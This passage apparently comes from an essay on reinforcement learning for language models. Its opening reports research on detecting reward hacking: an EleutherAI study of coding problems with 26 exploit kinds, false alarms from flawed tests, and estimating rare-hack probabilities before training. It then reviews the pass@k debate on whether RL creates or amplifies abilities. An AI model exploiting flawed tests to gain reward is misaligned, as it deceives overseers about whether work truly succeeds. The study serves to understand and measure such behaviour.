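Looking for the first occurrence creates a different problem, because even a good detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one episode in a thousand and each step has 512 episodes, it will raise a false alarm about every two steps (own arithmetic). *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports false alarms of this kind. The group measured hacking by comparing a flawed test with a secure one, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that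 the flawed test had missed.

That study is also a rare published account of exploits that mostly failed to spread. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, then trained models both in a single turn and with a chance to respond to feedback on their first attempt. The Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. In one run, measured hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward.

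Such failures are less likely to be published than a dramatic takeover, and researchers who study when exploits first appear have good reason to choose ones that models will find. Published onset times are therefore a poor guide to how often an exploit appears in ordinary training.

EleutherAI has also proposed estimating the probability of a rare hack before training and comparing it with the planned number of episodes. If the expected number of occurrences is far below one, the run might be safe from that hack. The group notes that the probability is hard to estimate because many different texts can carry out the same hack, and a sampling method may miss most of them. The probability can also rise during training, as rewards for other behaviour change the policy.

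### Whether RL creates behaviour or amplifies it

The value of such an estimate depends on a wider dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more common. Researchers often test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it is

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

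Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL changes this to 60% on one and 0.01% on the other. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average chance of solving a problem from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, RL lowers that average from 99% to 51% (own arithmetic).

Yue and colleagues found that, across several model families and kinds of task, RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems,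 compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. They concluded that RL had mostly made the policy better at finding reasoning it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it could solve.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, replied that many earlier RL runs had been too short and too focused on mathematics. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and regularly replaced the reference copy to keep the policy from getting stuck. On some tasks, the trained model found solutions that the base model never found, no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. Coverage fell on some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

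The two results are compatible if RL narrows what a model does on familiar problems and extends what it can do on unfamiliar ones. But neither rules out that the base model already produced the new behaviour very rarely. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear in 1,024 attempts only about 0.1% of the time (own arithmetic), so a pass@k test would almost certainly miss it. A training run as long as R1-Zero's would probably sample it several times, and RL could then amplify it until it looked like a new behaviour.

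Training can also make a combination of skills common without waiting for the base model to produce the whole combination by chance. Suppose a solution requires five unusual steps, and the base model takes each one 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model has about a one in 3 million chance of completing the full solution. If easier tasks reward the steps separately and raise each probability to 80%, the model completes the full solution about a third of the time (own arithmetic). Training has amplified steps the base model could already take, but the ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes.

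The disagreement therefore affects how to count the opportunities for a new behaviour to appear. If RL only amplifies what the base model already samples, a sensible forecast starts with the behaviour's initial probability and the number of episodes, or the number of decision points if the behaviour can begin anywhere in an episode. If training builds new combinations, that forecast will be too low, and the number and variety of updates will matter more, because later episodes come from a policy with different abilities.

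Recent work on agents gives some support to the second view but doesn't settle the matter. Pu and colleagues argue that their app-using agent expanded what its base model could do. Its average success rate rose by more than 50 percentage points, but amplification alone could also cause a large rise in the average. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that multi-turn interaction might help RL go beyond the base model.

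*Maco-RL* gives a more direct count. It compared two ways of choosing coding tasks and tracked those that a screening model had failed in all eight attempts. After 25 steps, uniform sampling had led to successes on 33 of these tasks, compared with 15 for a method that spent more episodes on partly mastered tasks. The second method's benchmark score was slightly higher, but the difference could be chance. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the screening model was not the one being trained. Still, the second method led to more new solutions late in training than early on. The developers suggest that practice on partly mastered tasks helped the policy solve others. If so, an episode late in training may be more likely to produce a new behaviour than one at the start.
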